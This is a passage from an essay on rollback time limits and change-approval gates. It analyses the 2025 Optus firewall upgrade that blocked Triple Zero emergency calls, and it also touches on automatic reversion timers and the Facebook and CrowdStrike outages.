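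An outage at Optus, an Australian telephone company, shows how badly such predictions can go wrong. On 18 September 2025, Optus's contractor Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls, devices that filter network traffic, and had finished 15 without trouble. According to an independent review summarised in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the sixteenth firewall as a precaution before upgrading it. Ordinary calls automatically took another route, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not.

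The outage lasted almost 14 hours. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reports that 605 people tried to reach the emergency services during the outage, that about 75 percent of the calls failed, and that two people died. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but police later told Optus that only two were connected, according to Information Age. In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duty to carry emergency calls.

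Undoing the change was easy once Optus understood what had happened. According to the timeline in Narromine News, the upgrade started at 12:30 a.m., Optus learned how serious the problem was at about 1:30 p.m., and staff cancelled the upgrade about 20 minutes later. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure. The upgrade meets a one-hour limit for reversal if the hour is counted from the decision to undo it. Counting from the start of the operation would require someone to predict how long a fault would go unnoticed.

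Setting the time limit also requires knowing how important each component is. Staff had rated the change "no impact" and listed the firewall as "low risk", so anyone using those ratings would have chosen a long limit. ECU Health ranks an urgent fault that affects one patient's care above the same fault on an office computer, but only after someone has reported it. A gate would need the same information about every machine in advance.

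Optus could set a one-minute limit for its whole network instead of judging each component. Almost every upgrade would then need approval, including those to all 18 firewalls, but an approver who had just seen 15 succeed would probably have approved the next. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure, and none noticed that it lacked a step to reroute calls.

The time limit therefore rescues the criterion by requiring predictions about duration and importance, which the original proposal had seemed to avoid.

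For some outages, an organisation can enforce a maximum duration instead of predicting one. For example, network equipment could restore its previous settings after ten minutes unless a test showed that emergency calls were getting through in every region. At Optus, this would have cut the outage to about ten minutes. At Facebook, the timer would have had to run on the network equipment itself, because engineers could not reach it remotely. CrowdStrike's sensor would have had to revert to the previous file after a crash. Somebody would still have to choose the right test. Engineers at Optus checked the upgrade afterwards but missed the rise in failed calls.
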